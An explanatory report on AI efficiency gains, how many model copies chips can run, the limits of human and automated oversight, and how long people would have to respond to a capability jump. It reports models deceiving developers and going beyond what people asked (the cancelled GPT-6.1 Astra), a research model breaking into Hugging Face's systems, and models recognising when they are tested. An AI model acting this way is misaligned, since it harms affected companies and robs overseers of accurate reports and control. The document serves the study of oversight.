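Estimates for training differ even more. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guessed that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50 times. The published estimates he collected run from about 1.1 to 300 times. Researchers often don't know how much computation a company used, and few tests stay useful long enough to compare old models with new ones.

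One of the highest recent estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligent AI. It found that, for models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to match an existing model fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. A critic replied that the estimate depended mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Later developers could easily match those two models with much less. The estimate is useful for predicting how fast competitors catch up, but it overstates how fast the best methods improve.

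The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest that METR used to test agents, gives cleaner data on a small scale, because contestants all train models to the same quality and publish what they changed. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found that efficiency at this scale improved about 1.6 times a year between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.2 times counting better training text. Nearly all of the gains came from doing fewer operations. Using the chips better contributed only about 10 percent over the whole contest.

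Byrnes made a similar comparison for GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. A model called nanochat now does equally well on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. He suggested how the saving might break down:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better text) = 600

Without the hardware, the saving is 100-fold, or about 1.9 times a year. He guessed at the factors, but his breakdown and Gundlach's results both suggest that Ho's tenfold rate can't come from better algorithms alone. Ho thought that much of the progress came from better training text, and that some improvements matter more as training runs get larger.

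### The largest steps so far

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. Earlier researchers had estimated that better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without several well-known improvements, and found that together these reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. They estimated that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

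The larger of these was the switch from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token after another, to the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. The other was the discovery from the Chinchilla experiments, described earlier, that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text.

| Improvement | Reduction in training computation |
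|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, in small test runs | 8 to 29 times |
| LSTM to Transformer, at the scale of 2017 training runs | 77 times |
| LSTM to Transformer, at the scale of 2023 training runs | 352 times |
| Better balance of model size and text, at the scale of 2023 training runs | 3.7 times |
| Mixture of experts (using only part of the model for each token) | 2 times |

The figures of 77 and 352 are extrapolations from test runs that used less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of a large 2023 training run, so the true gain at that scale could be quite different. If the figures are roughly right, a developer who switched in 2017 would have gained a factor of 77 quickly and a further factor of 4.6 over six years as training runs grew.

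Reasoning models were probably the one other step of this size. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an August 2025 analysis by Ho and Arden Berg, who found that these models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some tests. Two such steps between 2017 and 2026 would suggest roughly a one-in-five chance of another each year, though two cases are a very weak basis for a forecast. Neither step suddenly made existing abilities run on much less computing power, and reasoning models increased the amount used for each answer.

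Companies may also make large gains that they do not publish. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every leading company regularly finds efficiency improvements, often of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. He guessed that these added up to about fourfold a year. Byrnes calculated that this implied at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he thought far too high. He suspected that Amodei was counting some work twice. For example, a company that buys more chips may use them less efficiently until its engineers fix the problem, and it might then count the fix as a new gain. But Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a large language model, and Amodei has seen Anthropic's results. An occasional tenfold improvement inside one company is therefore plausible, even if Amodei's yearly total is too high.

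### DeepSeek's R1

The best-known recent example of a sudden fall in costs came from the Chinese company DeepSeek. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a reasoning model that did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, and let anyone download the weights. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

Much of the saving came from V3, the model DeepSeek had built R1 on. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it compresses its KV cache so that more copies fit in memory. DeepSeek reported that V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, less than half of what Meta reported for the much smaller Llama 3 70B. At $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments.

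Because the weights were public, other companies did not have to repeat this work. Microsoft offered R1 to its cloud customers on January 29, and Amazon did so a day later. Both could run R1 on chips they already had, but a company that wanted to use DeepSeek's methods in its own models had to train new models.

Investors feared that AI companies would now need fewer chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on January 27, and the company lost almost $600 billion in market value. But chip use did not fall. The world's stock of AI chips about tripled that year, and by the spring of 2026 AI companies were short of them.

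Trask put DeepSeek's efficiency gain at 25 to 50 times. That is close to the ratio of o1's price to R1's, but OpenAI's price included profit, and DeepSeek was not the first company to use a mixture of experts. V3 uses about an eighteenth of its weights for each token, but the technique's net gain is much less than 18 times, because a mixture-of-experts model needs more total weights to match a model that uses all of its weights. Gundlach and colleagues put the net gain at about 2 times, and Byrnes raised this to perhaps 3 for DeepSeek's version. R1 was a large and sudden change in who could use a reasoning model cheaply, though the underlying methods had improved more gradually.

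### The case for a much larger jump

All of these gains came from improving neural networks of broadly the kind in use today. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argued that a different kind of AI could need far less computing power. His main evidence is the human brain. A fairly small genome contains the instructions for building it, and the brain's outer layer, the cortex, repeats a similar pattern about 100 million times. People have used this one design to invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for. Byrnes concluded that human intelligence must come from a fairly simple learning method that researchers have not yet found and that language models lack.

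He guessed that an AI using this method could match a person in ability and speed on about one gaming GPU, and that developers could train it on similar hardware. Training would take a thousandth of the computation used for language models in 2022. If that means GPT-4, and Davidson's estimate for that model is right, training would take about 3 × 10²² operations. One H100 running at full speed would need about six months, and a dozen would need two weeks.

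Byrnes also expected the last part of the research to be very short. Language models become useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thought imitation also limits them. He expected an AI that had to work things out for itself to be unimpressive for a long time. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, learned this way. Getting it to the level of a skilled player was hard, but making it far better than any person then took little extra work. Byrnes guessed that getting from the first clearly relevant results to superintelligence would take researchers no more than 30 person-years of work, over zero to two calendar years. He thought all this was probably 5 to 25 years away.

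In this scenario, enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies would exist before anyone knew how to use them that way. This is the software-limited case that Shulman and Sandberg described in 2010. A small group could train the first system without an expensive cluster, and tens of thousands of groups could do the same once they knew how. The developers might not sell access, because they would not need the revenue to buy more chips.

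### The case for gradual progress

Critics doubt that such a method could stay undiscovered for so long, because AI companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better methods and should have found an easy one. Byrnes replied that useful ideas sometimes go unnoticed for years, as wheels on suitcases did. The example shows that this can happen, but few people were paid to improve suitcases, so the comparison may not hold for AI.

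According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a group at the University of Chicago reviewed the research, ran small tests of its own, and found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of computing power to develop and verify. If the next large advance is similar, a few people with gaming GPUs are unlikely to find it, and a large company would probably notice partial gains first.

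But improvements of this kind could also make a jump larger. If a method makes training eight times as efficient in a small test and 77 or more times as efficient in a full training run, its inventors may not know how good it is until they run it on a large cluster. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes the evidence on such methods as ambiguous and says it could support either side in the debate about whether AI research would speed itself up.

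Ryan Greenblatt's reply to *Foom and doom 1* accepted that AI could improve well beyond human level, but disagreed about how fast this would happen. He expected that once AI matched the best people, ten times as much computing power would improve it by only about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. On that estimate, a system would need far more than one gaming GPU to greatly surpass the best people. He thought the transition would more likely take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade, because computing power has been so important to progress.

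Byrnes and his critics draw different lessons from the history of language models. He believes that, apart from the Transformer and the correction of model sizes, better learning methods have improved efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. He infers that people get close to the best version of an approach soon after discovering it, so a new approach would also mature quickly. If efficient AI instead depends on thousands of small improvements, a new approach would need years of work. The speedrun fits neither view perfectly. Most records in its larger category improved only modestly on the previous one, and Gundlach took this as evidence that a few great algorithms matter most.

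Since Byrnes wrote, language models have also become more useful for research than he expected. He thought they would remain ordinary tools, like search engines and programming software, but Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its research and development work by August 2026. This makes it more likely that AI would help find any new method, and that the world would already have changed a good deal by the time it was found, though it doesn't show that language models can match people at everything. A jump as large as the one Byrnes describes remains possible, but no measured gain has come close to it.

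### How many brains the chips could run

If researchers did find a method as efficient as the brain, the number of copies would depend on how much computation a brain does. Nobody knows this precisely. A common estimate is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, while Byrnes prefers 10¹⁴. An H100 can do almost 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, so the 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025 could do about 3.2 × 10²²:

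3.2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁵ = 32 million brains

3.2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁴ = 320 million brains

The roughly 35 million H100e at the end of 2026 could run 70 million or 700 million copies. If the chips of 2025 reached only 30 percent of their peak speed, they could run about 10 million or 96 million.

Memory limits could lower these numbers much further. The brain has at least 100 trillion connections between its neurons. Storing each in one byte would take 100 terabytes, the memory of 1,250 H100s. If every copy needed its own set, 16 million H100s could hold fewer than 13,000 copies. Copies could share any connections they had not changed, as copies of today's models share weights, but Byrnes expects his kind of AI to keep learning as it works. His guess of a single gaming GPU can be right only if the AI needs a tiny fraction of that memory.

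By these figures, an H100e could run 2 to 20 brain-like AIs. Working around the clock, they would do 6 to 60 workdays of work a day, compared with the 3 to 27 estimated from Claude's work on gotree. The figures therefore don't suggest that running a brain-like AI would take far less computing power than running today's agents. In Byrnes' scenario, computing needs fall most in training, and the copies could do many things that current agents can't.

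### Who gains from better efficiency

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. More developers can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and each developer can make a better model with the same budget (the performance effect). Training a program that recognized 93 percent of the images in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Almost anyone could then afford such a program, but the largest companies had moved on to much better ones.

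They illustrated this with a company that spends heavily on computing, another with a moderate budget, and an individual. As efficiency improves, the first company reaches a new ability first. The second company reaches it later and the individual last, by which time the first company is far ahead again.

Suppose a developer can afford 1 percent of the computing power that the leader used to train its best model. The developer could train an equally good model once training became 100 times more efficient. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, that would take two years. It would take 14 months at the top of his range, 50 times a year, and more than six and a half years at the bottom, 2 times a year. If everyone learned of a hundredfold improvement on the same day, the developer could start training immediately.

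Usually, not everyone has access to a more efficient method. Leading companies employ many of the best researchers and now publish few details of their methods. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest these companies have another advantage, because a method that works better in larger training runs is most useful to the companies with the most chips. These companies can also run the most copies. In the earlier example, the large laboratory can run ten times as many copies as the small developer, both before and after running costs fall.

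Pilz and colleagues noted several exceptions. Smaller developers catch up if performance on a task has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits were more than 99 percent accurate by the early 2000s, so a larger budget could add little. A company can also publish its model's weights, as DeepSeek did, or have them stolen, and others can then use the model without paying to train it. Byrnes' scenario would be another exception, because a small group could be the first to understand the new method.

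A leader's advantage also matters less where a fixed level of ability is enough to do harm. A group that can design a dangerous virus is no less of a threat because a large company has a better model. Pilz and colleagues thought leaders could use their better models for defense, for instance to find software weaknesses before attackers do, but warned that this might not work in biology.

### Would cheaper AI leave chips idle?

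A tenfold gain in efficiency lets the same chips do ten times as much work, but customers may not want ten times as much. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found so many new uses for them. Many people in the AI industry expect the same with chips. The outcome depends on how strongly use responds to price, which economists call the elasticity of demand, here written e:

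change in chips needed = (efficiency gain)^(e − 1)

If e is 1.3, a tenfold gain doubles the number of chips that customers need. If it is 0.7, the number halves.

Past trends support the first case. The price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but *The Price of Progress* found that the cost of running the newest models on the same tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers used larger models and longer reasoning. Total token use was also growing about tenfold a year in 2026. These figures do not measure e directly, because models were also improving, and customers would have used them more even at the same price.

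Trask disagrees and thinks demand for chips could collapse. If a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation, he argues, 90 percent of the old computation was waste. Companies accepted the waste because being first was worth more to them than saving money, but they are now trying to remove it. He saw a sign of this in GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with less computing power than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI instead explained that OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model, and did not expect GPT-6 to use less computing power.

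Trask estimated that companies could eventually cut computation by a factor of between 140,000 and 5.5 billion. Most of this comes from an analogy with a library, where a librarian looks up one book instead of reading them all. He estimated the number of books in a section and pages in a book, and treated these numbers as possible savings. But models don't store knowledge on separate pages, and the small net gain from mixtures of experts shows how misleading such ratios can be. Trask himself called the estimates crude, and they are far too weak to support a forecast.

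His point about timing is stronger. A company can install a better method in a day, but its customers need months or years to find ten times as much work for AI. For a while after a large gain in efficiency, many chips could be idle and rents could fall sharply, even if total use later grew beyond its old level. A laboratory with a capable model could then rent chips that their owners would have refused to give up a month earlier, and each could run ten times as many copies as before.

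## Whether oversight can keep up with the number of copies

If a method let existing chips run ten times as many copies, people would have ten times as much work to check but would not read any faster. Oversight is limited by the number of people who can read and judge what the copies produce, and by how much computing power a developer devotes to automated checks.

### How much people could read

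Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's models produced 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. Reading each day's output would take about 80 million people, if each read 240,000 tokens per working day. That is roughly 8,000 times as many people as the frontier laboratories employed that year. The estimate of 80 million is optimistic because the 240,000 is based on how fast people think, and they read more slowly. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, the job would take 125 million people.

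Customers already do part of the oversight, since they read many of the answers they ask for and complain about bad ones. They do less of it with agents, because they may look only at the finished work and not at the hundreds of steps that led to it.

A developer could instead have its staff read a sample. Reading one token in 10,000 would take about 8,000 people, nearly as many as all the frontier laboratories employed. A sample of that size gives a good picture of what a model usually does, but it can easily miss something rare:

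chance of seeing a fault = 1 − (1 − share read)^(number of times it appears)

If a fault appears in 100 answers a day, readers who see one answer in 10,000 have a 1 percent chance of coming across it that day. It would have to appear 30,000 times for the chance to reach 95 percent, and the readers would still have to recognize it.

Copies that do research inside a company are harder to check. In Dean's forecast for early 2027, one company's 300,000 copies write 69 million tokens a second, or about 6 trillion a day. Reading one token in 10,000 would take 2,500 people who understand AI research.

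### What automated checking would cost

Another model can do most of the reading. The added cost is easy to estimate:

added computing power = share of tokens checked ÷ how many times cheaper the checker is

Dean assumed that a model using a tenth as much compute per token would check half of all tokens, which adds 5 percent (0.5 ÷ 10) to the compute needed. For the chips that served OpenAI's customers at the end of 2025, that would be about 43,000 H100e. A company that could run 300,000 copies without checking could run about 286,000 with it.

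Dean called this a very rough rule, and his table does not quite follow it. He allots monitoring 4 percent of the company's computing power at the end of 2027, but applying the rule to customers and AI researchers gives only 1 percent. The higher figure would fit the rule if the checker also read the company's experiments and the training data its models write. Either way, checking takes little computing power compared with running the copies. Even a checker as large as the model, reading everything, would only halve the number of copies.

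People still have to decide what to do about the outputs a checker flags. Suppose a checker reads half of the 4 billion messages ChatGPT handled each day in 2025. Suppose also that one message in a million is seriously harmful, that the checker flags 90 percent of the harmful messages it reads, and that a person needs five minutes to judge each flag. The number of people needed depends on how often the checker flags a harmless message.

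| Harmless messages flagged | Flags per day | People needed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 million | 21,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 202,000 | 2,100 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 22,000 | 230 | 8% |

Even a checker that wrongly flags only one harmless message in 1,000 would keep 21,000 people busy with flags, almost all of them mistaken. People who see so many false alarms may stop looking carefully. The checker would also miss more than half of the harmful messages, because it would overlook 200 of those it read and never read the 2,000 in the other half.

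Five minutes may be enough to review a chat message, but an expert might need days to judge a program of 16,000 lines or a week of experiments. A checker that takes little compute is also likely to be weaker than the model it checks, so it may miss subtle errors in work it could not have done itself. If the developer made the checker by distilling the same model, the two may have the same weaknesses. Recent models also recognize more often when they are being tested, so good test results are weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

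### Faults that every copy shares

Suppose a model fails dangerously on one task in a million. A person who did 100 tasks a day would need 27 years to do a million. A million copies of the model, each doing 100 tasks a day, would do 100 million tasks a day and fail dangerously on about 100 of them, or one every 14 minutes.

The developer would probably not find this fault before release. With 100,000 test tasks, it would have a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and it would need about 3 million for a 95 percent chance. The test tasks would also have to resemble real ones closely enough to trigger the fault.

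The example so far treats failures as random and so spread evenly over time, but copies of one model tend to fail for the same reason. Many copies can therefore start making the same mistake on the same day, which a million people would be unlikely to do. Suppose the model fails whenever it opens a file in a certain unusual format, and one task in a million involves such a file. If a popular program starts saving its files in that format, and they turn up in 1 percent of tasks, failures will rise from 100 to a million a day without any change to the model.

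Shared faults also make it less useful for copies to check one another. If two people each miss one mistake in 100, and their misses are independent, only one mistake in 10,000 gets past both. Two copies that miss the same mistakes let through one in 100, the same as one copy alone.

On the other hand, a developer can correct every copy within a couple of hours by sending out new weights. More copies also provide more evidence of faults. With 1,000 copies, the failure in the example would happen about once every ten days, and the developer might need months to collect enough cases to understand it. With a million copies, it would have 100 cases on the first day.

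This helps only if someone notices the failures. A crash or an angry customer would alert the developer quickly, but a wrong figure in a long report might not. If people looked at one task in 10,000, they would see one of these failures about every 100 days.

A correction can also take much longer to make than to send out. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a flaw in the research behind a model can end up in the trained model, where it may be hard to detect and fixing it means training again. A hurried correction could give every copy a new fault. People who run copies from downloaded or stolen weights would keep the old fault unless they chose to install the new version.

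### What happened to review when output doubled

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI work will overwhelm people long before the work becomes too difficult for them to understand. Researchers who worried about oversight had mostly expected it to break down because of that difficulty. Software companies are a good place to look for signs of overload, because programmers have long read one another's changes before accepting them.

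The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer got accepted per month. The company did not limit their use of AI.

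It reached the target after ten months. The average active developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Number of reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |
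| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |

These shares understate how much code went unread. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. About 11 of the 100 had no human reviewer, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

The number of changes with a written comment rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled. If comments had stayed at that level while the number of changes rose to 100 times what it was in early 2025, fewer than 1 percent of changes would have received one.

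However, the code does not seem to have become much worse. The share of changes that developers later undid fell slightly, because the number undone per developer rose by a factor of 1.4 while the number of all changes rose by a factor of 1.8. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

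It does suggest that a company can greatly reduce human review of ordinary software without immediate trouble, perhaps because automated review and testing catch many errors. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and fewer people were reading the code. He and colleagues warned that their measures miss some defects, as well as outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. A developer can also undo a bad code change, but an agent may be unable to take back an email or a payment.

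The same pattern appears in open-source AI projects. Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organizations and found that regular contributors submitted a median of 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell by 54 percent for changes with no detectable AI use and by 64 percent for changes with it. Because there was nearly three times as much code, the total number of comments may not have fallen. For accounts that used automated tools to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, the share of changes that another person formally reviewed fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

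Many programmers now use AI to decide which parts of a code change to look at. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent said they used AI to understand a change or guide their review, 25 percent used it to choose which parts deserved attention, and 89 percent checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were correct. Letting AI guide the review is probably a better use of a person's time than reading at random, but it makes people unlikely to look at anything the AI rates as unimportant.

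The laboratories show signs of the same change. Anthropic has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot keep up with the code Claude writes. Bodkin and colleagues quote one OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore, and another who says that people were still reading it one or one and a half model generations ago. These are individual remarks, and neither company has published figures on how well its staff understand what the models produce.

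Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. Outside auditors would pick a piece of research and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it without letting AI answer. If they could not explain the work, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on it until they could. If people failed to understand a quarter of the work, auditing 17 randomly chosen pieces would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one such failure. If they failed to understand 10 percent, 22 audits would have a 90 percent chance. A trial of that size would take the auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150.

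No laboratory has tried this yet. It could reveal a capacity problem, in which people had generally lost track of what the models were doing, but it would not find a fault that occurs once in a million tasks.

### Copies inside the laboratory

Once a company releases a model, customers, researchers and competitors can test it. Before that, outsiders may not know that it exists, and they have no way to count its copies. Estimates of a company's total chips help only a little, because the number of copies depends on how many of those chips run the model. A model running on all of a company's chips would have about 17 times as many copies as the same model running on the 6 percent that Dean expected a company to use for AI researchers.

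A model can do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in (cited in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

It is unclear how far the European Union's AI Act covers models that a company never releases. Ord wrote in 2025 that the Act requires oversight of the largest models only when a company puts them on the European market, and warned that governments might therefore be unable to tell whether AI progress was accelerating. Andrš argues that the Act may apply even to unreleased models.

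American state laws address internal use more directly. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the plan must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

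In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with such a law, after California and New York, and added a requirement for independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how much less the public learns about a model before its release.

| | Model available to customers | Model used only inside the company |
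|---|---|---|
| Public report on the model | Yes, by the time of release | No |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments | To the state, normally every three months | To the state, normally every three months |
| Serious incidents | To the state within 72 hours | To the state within 72 hours |

The quarterly summaries and incident reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The threshold for a serious incident is also high. If a model broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone or causing enormous damage, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. The yearly audits start in 2028 and examine whether a company follows the law. The Act does not specifically require developers to state the number of copies in their public reports, incident reports or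 quarterly summaries.

Companies publish some of this information voluntarily. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported how much of their research is done by AI and how often people have to step in. OpenAI's figure of about three agent-workdays for every human shift among its research staff is fairly close to a count of copies. But the companies choose what to report, and neither has named a level at which it would slow down. Both have also promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which would let the evaluators check such figures.

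Others want the government to require more. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). A developer could probably report how many copies it is running without much difficulty, since it already has to manage the load on its chips. But if it reported only every three months, a new model could run on most of its chips for weeks before the government found out.

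## How much time people would have to respond, and what could lengthen it

The response window is the time between a jump in capability and the point at which people can no longer limit or reverse its effects. To limit a new model in that time, people have to notice that it is much more capable than the last one, find out what it can do, decide on a response and carry it out on the chips. Any of these steps can cause delay, as can slow reporting. A laboratory can switch its own chips to a new model within hours or days and rent a large data center within a month or two, so a slower response may have to deal with millions of copies already at work.

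### Noticing, testing, deciding and acting

A company can notice dangerous behavior quickly if it monitors its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring that the company set up after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Detectors check every token a model writes, and larger automated systems investigate anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a serious security breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and if they can't, they should pause the activity. The monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers, four times Dean's estimate for a similar check. Chips that could run 7 million copies without monitoring could run about 5.8 million with it.

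A sudden gain in ability is harder to spot, because a model can become far more capable without misbehaving. Companies look for such gains by testing models during development. On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It told the public on August 18 and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September. That gave the company about a month's warning before the release and everyone else roughly three weeks at most.

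Testing by outsiders takes longer. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to only a few approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance to use it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI announced a general release twelve days after news of the request, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, Fortune (2026) reported, but he gave no details, so it is hard to tell what the delay achieved. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks because harder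 questions take more time to answer.

A government can save time by stopping a model first and examining it afterward. The US order barring foreigners from using Fable 5 came three days after the model's release and lasted 18 days. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, officials worried about a possible way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, so it limited use inside the company too.

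Once someone decides to stop a model, its developer can do so almost immediately on its own chips. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision. But this system covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, and no company can switch off copies that other people run from stolen or published weights.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the new model looked likely to be a major improvement, especially at doing tasks without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked without checking with them (Ray,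 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had to weigh the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

The decision meant that customers got no copies of the model, and OpenAI made it within a month of launching the previous one. But it was an easier decision than most people would face after a large jump in capability. OpenAI's own tests had found bad behavior, and the company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra until it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Those tests would not have given OpenAI a reason to cancel a model that behaved well in all of them but could do the work of millions of people. A company that cancels a release can also still run copies for its own staff, although Jain said OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside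 the company as well.

### Three timelines

The time available to respond depends mostly on how many copies can run and how many companies can run them. Suppose a laboratory controls computing capacity equivalent to 7 million H100 chips, about as much as OpenAI may have at the end of 2026. It runs the new model on half of this capacity on the first day and on all of it within a week, and its supply of chips quadruples each year.

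An expensive model needs 3,000 H100e per copy, as in Ord's example of $10,000 an hour, and that number falls by a factor of five each year. A cheap model needs one H100e per copy. For comparison, suppose a researcher publishes a method that lets a copy run on a tenth of an H100e. Developers take 100 days to train models that use the method, then run them on a quarter of the world's chips. The world starts with 35 million H100e, and the stock doubles each year.

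| Time since the jump | Expensive model, one laboratory | Cheap model, one laboratory | Cheap published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1,200 copies | 3.5 million copies | None yet |
| One week | 2,300 | 7 million | None yet |
| 100 days | 5,300 | 10 million | 106 million |
| One year | 47,000 | 28 million | 175 million |

If a review of the expensive model took as long as the one for GPT-5.6, fewer than 3,000 copies would be running when the review ended. The laboratory would not reach 100,000 copies until about 15 months after the jump. Theft would also matter less because, as Ord pointed out, a thief still has to pay to run the model. Ten thousand H100s would run three copies, though that could still be enough for someone who wanted answers to only a few questions, such as how to obtain a biological weapon.

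The laboratory could switch most of its chips to the cheap model in the three days the government took to act on Fable 5. Outsiders would have useful time to respond only if they learned about the model before the laboratory finished it, or if the laboratory held it back.

If the inventors published the method, people would have 100 days before the first copies ran, but nobody could withdraw it. To stop developers from using it, a government would have to reach every one with enough chips to train a model, including those in other countries. If the inventors also published the weights of a trained model, as DeepSeek did with R1, people would lose most of the 100 days.

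### What each lever does to the number of copies

Companies and governments could slow the growth in several ways, most of which are still proposals.

| Lever | Status in late 2026 | Effect on the number of copies | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | In use, mostly voluntary | Keeps customers' copies few at first | Copies inside the company |
| Cap on chips for a new model | An idea that a company could adopt alone | Sets a limit that can rise on a schedule | Gains in efficiency, if the cap counts only chips |
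| Reporting of inference capacity | Companies publish some related figures | None directly, but others notice a jump sooner | Anyone who does not report |
| Checks on cloud customers | Proposed in the US | Keep thieves and banned customers off rented chips | A laboratory's own chips |
| Controls built into chips | Mostly proposals | Could limit where chips work, or for how long | Most chips already in use |
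| International agreement | US-China incident channel announced; limits only proposed | Could limit copies in several countries at once | Hidden chips and countries that do not join |

Staged release has the longest record. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research in closed test environments, use inside the company, and release to customers. Staff can look for problems at each stage before more people get access. But the American government has little power to require this. After reports that the government had given GPT-5.6 a "green light", a White House official told Axios that companies needed no such permission, and pointed to the executive order of June 2, which rules out mandatory licensing. The White House and OpenAI also disagreed about who should evaluate risks. The White House had put the National Security Agency in charge, while OpenAI preferred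 the Commerce Department's center, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

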